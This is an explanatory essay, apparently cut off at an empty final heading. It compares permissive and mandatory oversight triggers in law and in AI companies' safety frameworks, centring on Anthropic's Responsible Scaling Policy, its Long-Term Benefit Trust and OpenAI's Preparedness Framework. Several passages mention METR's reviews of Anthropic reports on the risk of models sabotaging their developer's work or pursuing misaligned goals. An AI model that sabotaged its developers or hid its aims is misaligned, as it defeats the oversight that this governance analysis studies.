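# Permissive and Mandatory Triggers in AI Oversight: When Overseers May Act and When They Must

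## How an oversight trigger works, and what "may" and "shall" change

An oversight trigger is a rule that gives an overseer, someone whose job is to check another's decisions, the power or the duty to step in when a particular event occurs. Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) contain many such rules. Most of them concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

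Suppose a company plans to release a new model next month. In one country, a public agency has a permissive trigger, meaning it may examine the model before release. It can also examine a different model or do nothing, without breaking any rule. In another country, the agency has a mandatory trigger, meaning it must examine the model before release and fails in its duty if it doesn't.

Either kind of rule can apply to any oversight body, whether a regulator, a committee of the company's board, a trust with rights over the company or an outside auditor. The case for duties is that officials tend not to use an optional power when it would matter most, with a release date close and a rival about to launch. The case for discretion is that a fixed duty uses scarce staff on harmless products, and that people under a duty still find room for choice in how they interpret the rule's other words.

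### The five parts of a trigger

That last point is easiest to see in an example. Here is an invented clause that looks strict:

> If the Agency determines that a frontier model poses a significant risk, the developer shall promptly arrange an appropriate external review, and the Agency shall take the results into account.

Although both verbs in this clause are "shall", a model could still reach the public without outside review and without anyone breaking the law. A trigger has five parts, and this one leaves room for choice in all of them.

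1. The trigger condition is the event, measurement or finding that brings the rule into play. Here it is "significant risk", a phrase on which two honest experts could easily differ.
2. The determination is the decision that the condition holds, and it always belongs to someone. Here it belongs to the Agency, which has no obligation to look. Until the Agency decides, the rest of the clause is idle.
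3. The duty falls on a particular party, either the overseer or the developer. Here the developer has to arrange the review, and so picks the reviewer.
4. The rule calls for some act by some time. "Appropriate" leaves the depth of the review open, "promptly" sets no date, and the developer could release the model first and arrange the review afterwards.
5. Something follows from the result, or nothing does. The Agency could take a bad report "into account" by reading it and filing it.

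Clauses of this kind are common in law. The "shall" imposes a duty only after somebody has judged that the condition holds, so the discretion lies in that judgment.

A drafter could close most of the gaps by writing that "within 30 days after a developer reports training a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, the Agency shall test the model for a listed set of abilities and publish the results, and the developer shall not release the model before publication." The ban on release matters most because it changes what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the looser clause the developer could still release the model, but under this one it has to wait, which gives it a strong reason to complain about the agency's inaction.

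A precise trigger condition can be a poor measure of risk, though. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes computing power in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* as easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk. A limit based on it can miss smaller models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. Most developers have therefore preferred capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger precautions apply. These track the danger more closely but require more judgment, and the Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question. Much of the discretion in AI oversight therefore lies in deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, regardless of whether the rule uses "may" or "shall".

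### What courts make of "may"

Courts have long argued over permissive wording. An early authority is *Julius v Lord Bishop of Oxford and Another*, which the House of Lords decided in 1880. Dr Julius had complained that the rector of Clewer departed from the authorised ritual in the Communion service. Under the Church Discipline Act 1840, it "shall be lawful" for a bishop to issue a commission of inquiry on such a complaint. Julius argued that the bishop had to issue one, but the Lords held that the phrase gave the bishop a power but not a duty.

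Lord Cairns added, however, that something in the nature of the act, its object, the conditions for doing it or the position of the people it would benefit may "couple the power with a duty". A permissive phrase can therefore oblige an official to act if the surrounding scheme supports that reading strongly enough, though in *Julius* it did not.

American law gives firmer protection to officials who decline to act. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The FDA refused and the prisoners sued. The Court held, largely for practical reasons, that judges should presume they have no power to review an agency's decision not to enforce. An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether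 its staff would do more good elsewhere, whether it would win, and whether it has the resources to act at all, and it knows more about these things than a judge does. The Court also noted that an agency coerces nobody when it declines to act, and that when it does act, it gives a court something definite to examine.

The presumption does not hold where Congress has supplied guidelines for using the power. The drug statute supplied none and only "authorized" the FDA to conduct examinations and investigations. The Court contrasted it with a labour statute from an earlier case, *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about a union election and, on finding probable cause of a violation, "shall" bring a lawsuit. The duty to sue depended on the Secretary's finding, but a court could still review a refusal to sue because the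 statute clearly defined the factors for the decision. A duty can therefore still bind an official who has discretion over the finding that triggers it, if the law defines tightly enough what the official has to find.

The prisoners also relied on a policy statement in which the FDA had described itself as "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The Court rejected this argument because it thought the language vague and the agency had attached it to a rule that it never adopted. The justices left open a narrow exception for an agency whose refusal to enforce is so sweeping that it abdicates its responsibilities. A Department of Justice brief describes a suit over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action, in which the challengers relied on the commission's own regulations and also argued that it had abdicated its responsibilities. The appeals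 court rejected both arguments.

Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but disagreed with the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce, while deferring to an agency that is rationing limited resources. He also observed that the FDA had given written reasons, as federal law may well have required. A rule can build on the idea of written reasons by making review the norm and letting a named person waive it only by recording why. This arrangement, called a reasoned waiver here, leaves the overseer some discretion.

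### What "shall" adds

Replacing "may" with "shall" creates a duty, but a court can enforce it only if it is definite. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, for failing to protect parts of Utah from off-road vehicles. They relied on a statute that lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld". The Court unanimously held that such a claim can succeed only if the agency failed to take a discrete action that the law requires.

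The groups' best argument was that the bureau had to manage certain areas so that they stayed suitable for preservation as wilderness. The Court agreed that the bureau had to meet this goal, but the bureau had wide discretion over how to do so, and a judge who ordered general compliance would end up managing the land. Justice Scalia contrasted this duty with a law that gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to issue certain regulations. A court could order the FCC to issue them but could not dictate their content.

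The groups also pointed to a management plan in which the bureau wrote that one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Court read this as a statement of priorities that depended on funding and on more pressing work. It also warned that if judges enforced such plans, the bureau would write vaguer ones. That warning has some bearing on AI companies' safety frameworks, the published policies describing how they will assess and limit severe risks. This branch of law does not govern those frameworks, but a company that expects readers to enforce every "will" has the same motive to write vaguely.

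A duty without a date raises a further problem, which is how late an agency has to be before a court will step in. American courts usually start from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 1979 consumer groups had asked the FCC to determine whether the telephone company AT&T had earned too much in 1978. The FCC collected comments by the end of that year and then did nothing for almost five years, missing the target dates it had given Congress. The court drew six considerations, now known as the TRAC factors, from its earlier cases:

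- A "rule of reason" governs the time an agency takes.
- A timetable in the statute can give that rule its content.
- Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake.
- The court should consider what the agency would have to put off in order to hurry.
- The court should weigh the interests that the delay harms, and how badly.
- Delay can be unreasonable without any bad motive on the agency's part.

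The judges did not apply the test to the FCC because the agency promised to act. They kept the case open and ordered a progress report every 60 days. They also said the delay had, in practice, let AT&T's allegedly excessive returns become the accepted ones. When an agency delays something it must do, the effect can be much the same as when it doesn't use a power it may use. Gavoor and Platt (2025), writing in the *Administrative Law Review*, call the test's factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and want a more structured test based on how an agency operates and what deadlines Congress has set.

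Mandatory wording has had the least effect on officials who enforce the law on others. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, who took their three daughters one evening in 1999. By her account, she contacted the police repeatedly over more than five hours, and they kept telling her to wait. Her husband murdered the children. Under Colorado law, an officer with probable cause to believe that someone had violated such an order "shall arrest" that person or, if an arrest would be impractical, seek a warrant. The majority did not believe that this wording made enforcement truly mandatory. It reasoned that police discretion had long coexisted with such statutes, and that a true mandate would need a stronger indication from the legislature. The majority also found it unclear whether the law entitled her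 to an arrest, an application for a warrant or just reasonable efforts to enforce the order.

The formal holding was narrower than that reasoning. The Court held that Gonzales had no property interest in enforcement that the federal Constitution protects, and it left Colorado free to create its own remedy. Justices Stevens and Ginsburg dissented. The New York Times reported that they saw removing police discretion as integral to the states' answer to under-enforcement in domestic violence cases. The legislative history supports them. The majority's own opinion quotes a Colorado lawmaker explaining the bill: "The police must make probable cause arrests." The legislature apparently wanted to remove discretion and used "shall", the ordinary word for doing so, but the Court did not find the word strong enough.

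In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that federal guidelines on whom to arrest first violated statutes saying that the Department of Homeland Security "shall" arrest certain noncitizens. The Court held that the states had no standing, meaning no right to bring the suit, and did not decide whether the department was obeying the statutes. It noted that all five administrations over 27 years had found that they lacked the resources to arrest everyone covered. The Court suggested that the outcome might differ if Congress named who may sue and authorised judges to order arrests, but it left open whether such a law would be constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits States' Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies* predicts that the ruling will affect states' challenges to federal enforcement well outside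 immigration.

These cases suggest that a regulator's duty under an AI law is easiest to enforce when the law names one act, sets a date for it and gives somebody the right to sue. A duty to test a model and publish the results by a fixed day fits that description far better than a duty to punish violations. Duties that no court will enforce may still work, since most officials try to follow the law and a legislature can question them or cut their budget. The American cases concern public bodies, however. A board committee or a trust is governed by company law and its own founding documents, where the same verbs may be read differently.

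### Why a body might hold back

An agency may leave a power unused because enforcement takes money and staff, because other cases look more urgent, or because it expects to lose. These reasons have come up in court. Sant'Ambrogio (2012) lists presidential priorities, congressional capture and mismanagement among the causes of delay in American agencies.

AI oversight gives further grounds for suspicion. A thorough review may need six weeks when the launch is two weeks away. A committee inside a company knows that a rival may release first, and a government may worry about its national industry. The overseer may also depend on the developer for access to the model, technical explanations, or fees. Fear of error also discourages review, because a company whose harmless product is delayed complains at once and can count its losses, whereas a skipped review goes unnoticed unless something goes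 wrong. American law probably adds to this imbalance, since an agency is much more exposed to lawsuits when it acts than when it does nothing.

A duty helps with some of these pressures more than others. An official who must review every model can tell an impatient company that the review is not optional. But a duty does not provide staff or expertise, and the overseer depends just as much on the developer for information.

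### When an unused power counts as evidence

An agency that can block the release of dangerous models might block none in five years for several reasons. Perhaps no model was dangerous enough. Perhaps developers knew about the power and fixed risky models before the agency had to act, in which case the power worked without being used. Or perhaps the agency ignored dangerous models. The number of blocked releases is zero in every case, so that number alone is very weak evidence of which one happened.

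Non-use here means that an oversight body leaves a power unexercised when the condition for using it appears to hold. To identify non-use, one must ask whether the condition did hold, whether the body knew, and what it did instead. Ignorance is only a partial excuse, because a body that could have asked for the facts and never did also made a choice. The body's other actions matter because overseers often work informally, and a quiet request that makes a developer postpone a release may achieve more than a formal order.

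The telephone case shows how the questions work, even though the FCC had a duty to decide. The FCC had allowed AT&T a return of up to ten percent. The actual return for 1978 was 10.22, 10.1, 10.02 or 9.89 percent, depending on the method of calculation, so whether the condition held was in dispute, and the FCC had to settle it. The FCC certainly knew of the issue, since it had a formal petition and two letters from the chairman of a congressional subcommittee. But it clearly failed to act, because it only collected comments and promised staff recommendations that did not arrive. The FDA's refusal in the lethal injection case was different. The agency knew of the practice, doubted that it had jurisdiction, and explained in writing that it generally took such cases only where it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud. One can disagree with that policy, but the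 agency had considered the request and given an answer that others could criticise.

Mandatory triggers need the same scrutiny. A duty to review every model above some threshold can produce no reviews for years if the threshold is too high, developers keep their models just below it, or nobody measures whether models exceed it.

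## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy that contains both a mandatory and a permissive trigger concerning external review of the company's risk assessments. The mandatory trigger applies to Anthropic, and the permissive one applies to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023 and was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by AI governance researchers at GovAI. Anthropic had revised it eight times by early November 2026, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

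### What the Trust is

The Trust is a group of outsiders that can choose some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic set it up with five trustees from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and gave it a class of shares that nobody else holds. These shares let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees own no part of the company and are independent of its management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) noted in July when the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

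Anthropic filed the papers for its share offering in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from them that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. On that reading, the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Electing directors is a clumsy way for the trustees to check a single risk assessment. They need a narrower tool for that, and the policy has included one since April 2026.

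### When Anthropic must commission a review

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions in the public version. The report describes the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. In section 3.6 of the policy, Anthropic says it will "work toward" external review of these reports. It commits to completing a full external review, with at least one reviewer, only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

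A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires three findings:

- Capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
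- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because these gains multiply, a field that normally improves ninefold in a year would have to improve 81-fold.

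Anthropic itself makes the findings that determine whether its duty applies, and all of them call for judgment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, give final approval to each Risk Report. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means.

More people can decide whether the second condition, significant redaction, is met. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can make that judgment, and the wording suggests that any one of them can make it alone. At least 200 employees also see the full report and can raise concerns about what the public version leaves out.

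The pairing is sensible because outsiders can judge any evidence Anthropic publishes, and a reviewer must see any evidence it withholds. But Anthropic has to choose between publishing and withholding only after it has found its own model highly capable. Even if the trustees were certain that Anthropic had hidden the most important information from the public version, the company would have no duty to commission a review.

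### The Trust's power to request one

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, let the Trust bypass that finding. If the Trust requests an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, Anthropic must conduct it. The trustees do not have to give a reason or show anything about the model's abilities. The Trust therefore holds a permissive trigger that, when used, places a duty on Anthropic. The review may be public or private, and the clause does not specify who chooses.

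The same revision gave the Trust a veto over the choice of reviewers. Two months earlier, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had promised only to consult it. Under version 3.4 the Trust's part varies from decision to decision:

| Decision | Who makes it | The Trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is highly capable | Anthropic | None stated |
| Whether a report is significantly redacted | The officer, chief executive, board or Trust | Can decide alone |
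| Whether to have a review when neither condition holds | Anthropic, or the Trust by request | Can compel one |
| Who the reviewers are | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve |
| Whether an ordinary Risk Report is adequate, and what to deploy | The chief executive and the officer | Learns of it afterwards |
| Whether to accept a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board and the Trust | Must approve |
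| Whether to amend the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Gives advice |

An argument from marginal risk claims that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. When such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the officer cannot approve the report by themselves. This is the only case in which the Trust can veto a report, and it is where competition is most likely to sway the company's judgment. The policy does not specify who must decide whether the argument played a major role.

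### What a review can change

A review under section 3.6 may come too late to affect the decision it concerns. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within one week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt, so the comments can arrive up to 37 days after the trustees first see the report. Ordinarily, the trustees see it only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it and any resulting deployment plans. The clause does not require Anthropic to delay a release until the review is finished. Anthropic writes that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

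The reviewers' freedom to publish is much stronger. Anthropic may not restrict what they publish, including criticism of its own conduct, except for confidential information, and it asks them to judge whether its redactions were reasonable. It does not have to accept their recommendations, so a review's influence depends on how the public and the company's employees respond to it.

The board can also change the policy. It could remove the Trust's right to request reviews after only consulting the Trust, although trustees who had elected most of the directors would be well placed to prevent this. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, but promises to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed the main procedures. The check does not cover whether Anthropic's judgments were right.

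### How earlier duties changed

Anthropic has revised several requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, sometimes after finding them hard to meet. The first version required it to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the most recent round three days late and said the delay had allowed better testing. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

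An overrun of three days is trivial, but anyone could count it because the duty had a numerical limit. Anthropic admitted to other shortfalls at the same time. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models appreciably less safe, and it replaced the margin with a more general requirement to estimate how abilities would grow.

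In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which lists the attackers against whom it must protect its more dangerous models. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating its safeguards than through theft by an employee. Anthropic may well be right, but it still made its duty easier to satisfy by redefining what the standard covered.

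The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had publicly committed, in the words of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so it had to wait if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

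Some duties to delay survived in an appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Both duties depend on information about rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack. Version 3.1 added in April that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances, so pausing had changed from mandatory to optional in most situations.

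Anthropic has also redrawn its thresholds. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give such groups significant help, but judged that they fell short of the new threshold. In July the company revised the threshold for automated research, which determines whether a review is compulsory. It clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had "proven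 difficult to operationalize".

### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the February rewrite in a personal capacity, arguing that hard requirements had distorted safety work. The three-month interval is a plausible example, since staff who had to finish a round of tests on schedule had less time to improve the tests. Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

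Critics replied that people had relied on the old requirements. Someone who takes a job because a company has promised to stop under certain conditions cannot easily undo that choice if the company drops the promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes approvingly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He means responsible practices in general, but a promise not to deploy unsafe models would be an obvious example.

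GovAI narrowly sided with Karnofsky, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had reserved the power to revise its commitments. But the old duty was never as firm as its wording, because the company could repeal it. Anthropic feared a situation in which it paused while its rivals went on, and it withdrew the commitment before that situation arose, so nobody knows whether it would have honored the duty under real pressure.

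### Which reviews have taken place

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's risk assessments several times, apparently without either trigger applying. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done most of this work. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of an internal critique, and METR asked the company to confirm the assumptions behind the argument, though METR could not publish the answers.

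Under the rules in force in early 2026, Anthropic had to write a formal case about misalignment, the pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, once a model crossed a certain research threshold. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It therefore published another sabotage report anyway, as it had promised to do when it launched the previous model. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy in March.

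METR was harsher in May about the first full Risk Report, which Anthropic had published in February. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. METR added that Anthropic had not accounted for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic had not been required to allow this review, since the Trust's right to request reviews was only days old and the company had not found any model highly capable.

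The August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, acknowledged that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By the company's own judgment, then, no model was highly capable and no review was compulsory. The Trust did not request one either, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* and The Next Web both reported. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had the authority to request a review and wrote that it should do so next time, at a minimum.

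METR still reviewed two parts of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, which the policy would not have allowed in a compulsory review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

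Anthropic promised better access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, and announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

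The public and private versions of the August report differed on this point. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the acceleration just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

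Readers of the public version could not have known how close the decision was, which is a good argument that the report was significantly redacted. The Trust could have made that judgment alone, but it would have had no effect unless Anthropic also found that the models were highly capable.

### Whether the threshold has now been crossed

The company's position has since shifted. Its share-offering documents state that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted.

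Anthropic could still disagree in good faith. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI, and the year before October 2025 is not necessarily the right baseline. The policy's test also depends on whether the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A compulsory review might not have made this evidence public either, since the policy forbids reviewers to disclose confidential information.

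There is no public record that Anthropic has since found any model highly capable, or that the Trust has made a request since August. If the company makes that finding, the duty could apply to its next Risk Report, due between November 2026 and February 2027.

It is harder to say whether the Trust's inaction counts as non-use. Its power has no trigger condition, so nobody can identify a moment when the trustees should have used it. They may have seen no need while METR was already reviewing. Even so, a request would have made the review obligatory rather than voluntary and given the trustees a veto over the reviewers.

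Anthropic has gone beyond its promises. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time.

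## OpenAI and other developers: what their frameworks promise and how releases were decided

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The researchers did the study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Readers can use its close reading of the texts to see where companies bind themselves and where they only reserve a right to act.

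### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues drew up 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent overall, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The standard is harsh, since the older industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies had left out commitments that some competitor had already made.

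One criterion is whether a company commits to halt development if it can't put the necessary safeguards in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such commitments among the features that developers' policies share, but their strength varies a great deal. No company scored above 50 percent on this criterion. OpenAI reached that score by committing to "halt further development" at its highest threshold, though it had written nothing about withdrawing a model already in use. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got the same score after writing only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's duty to stop is very different from xAI's right to stop, so the scores are probably too coarse to separate companies on this point.

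Most of the twelve frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing. This wording gives a company a permissive trigger over its own conduct. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be practical while so much about the technology is uncertain, but it means outsiders can't predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The frameworks did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent for describing how the company decides whether a model goes ahead.

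Some commitments weakened during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by outside red teams, who attack a system to find its flaws. By August it wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind also revised its framework during the study. Stelling and colleagues point out that if a company doesn't explain its changes, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or backed away from a promise.

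Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, also scored zero for internal audit of their compliance. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since partly closed this gap with rules on what reviewers may publish when a review is compulsory.

These scores grade documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored 38 percent for governance, while Google DeepMind scored 12 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

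The scores also predate changes to the frameworks. Anthropic scored 34 percent before it dropped its main commitment to pause. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers models that OpenAI has released to the public but only some risks from models used inside the company. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, then announced in August that it would revise that too.

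### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies measure their own risk against what competitors do. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards in the same area. It must first confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

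This clause is a permissive trigger for relaxing a duty. OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival, but its safeguards could fall close to the rival's level. If every developer had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. The duty to announce the change is the more useful protection because outsiders can check it. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in either of its August 2026 posts about Astra, the model that has tested the framework hardest.

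Meta's 2025 framework depended on rivals in a less obvious way. Meta committed to stop developing a model if safeguards failed, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A careless rival could therefore remove Meta's obligation by developing a model that could do the same damage, and Meta would not have to announce anything.

Google DeepMind went further and made its whole framework conditional, writing in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues also found soft wording in specific commitments. Google DeepMind listed safeguards that it "may include" once a model crosses a threshold for misuse, and it only aimed to tell governments if a model posed a material risk to public safety. It left decisions to unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

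Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards fall across the industry. The companies have a serious counterargument, which Anthropic also used in 2026, that one developer's restraint does little good if the same capability is available elsewhere. This argument is strongest when a rival's model is already public and just as dangerous, and much weaker when a company only expects a rival to release such a model.

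### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework's two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

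These are mandatory triggers, and the people who decide whether they apply are OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work among three bodies:

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, assesses a model's capabilities and recommends safeguards.
- OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints, approves or rejects the recommendations. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't hold up a release by withholding its opinion.
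- The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand reports, and the board may reverse them "where necessary".

Only the committee is an overseer in the full sense, because the advisory group works for the people it advises. The committee's powers are all permissive. In September 2024, four months after forming it, OpenAI announced that the committee would be independent of management and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

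In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California gave that power firmer backing. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI from agreeing to this. They let it proceed on conditions. The committee had to remain part of the nonprofit, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could observe the company's board meetings but not sit on its board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors had to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee could also require precautions, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

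That last condition is unusually strong because it lets OpenAI's committee stop a model, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review. Neither power has a trigger condition. The attorneys general made sure that the committee has its power but let it decide when to use it. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has ever used its power.

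### Reviews under a deadline

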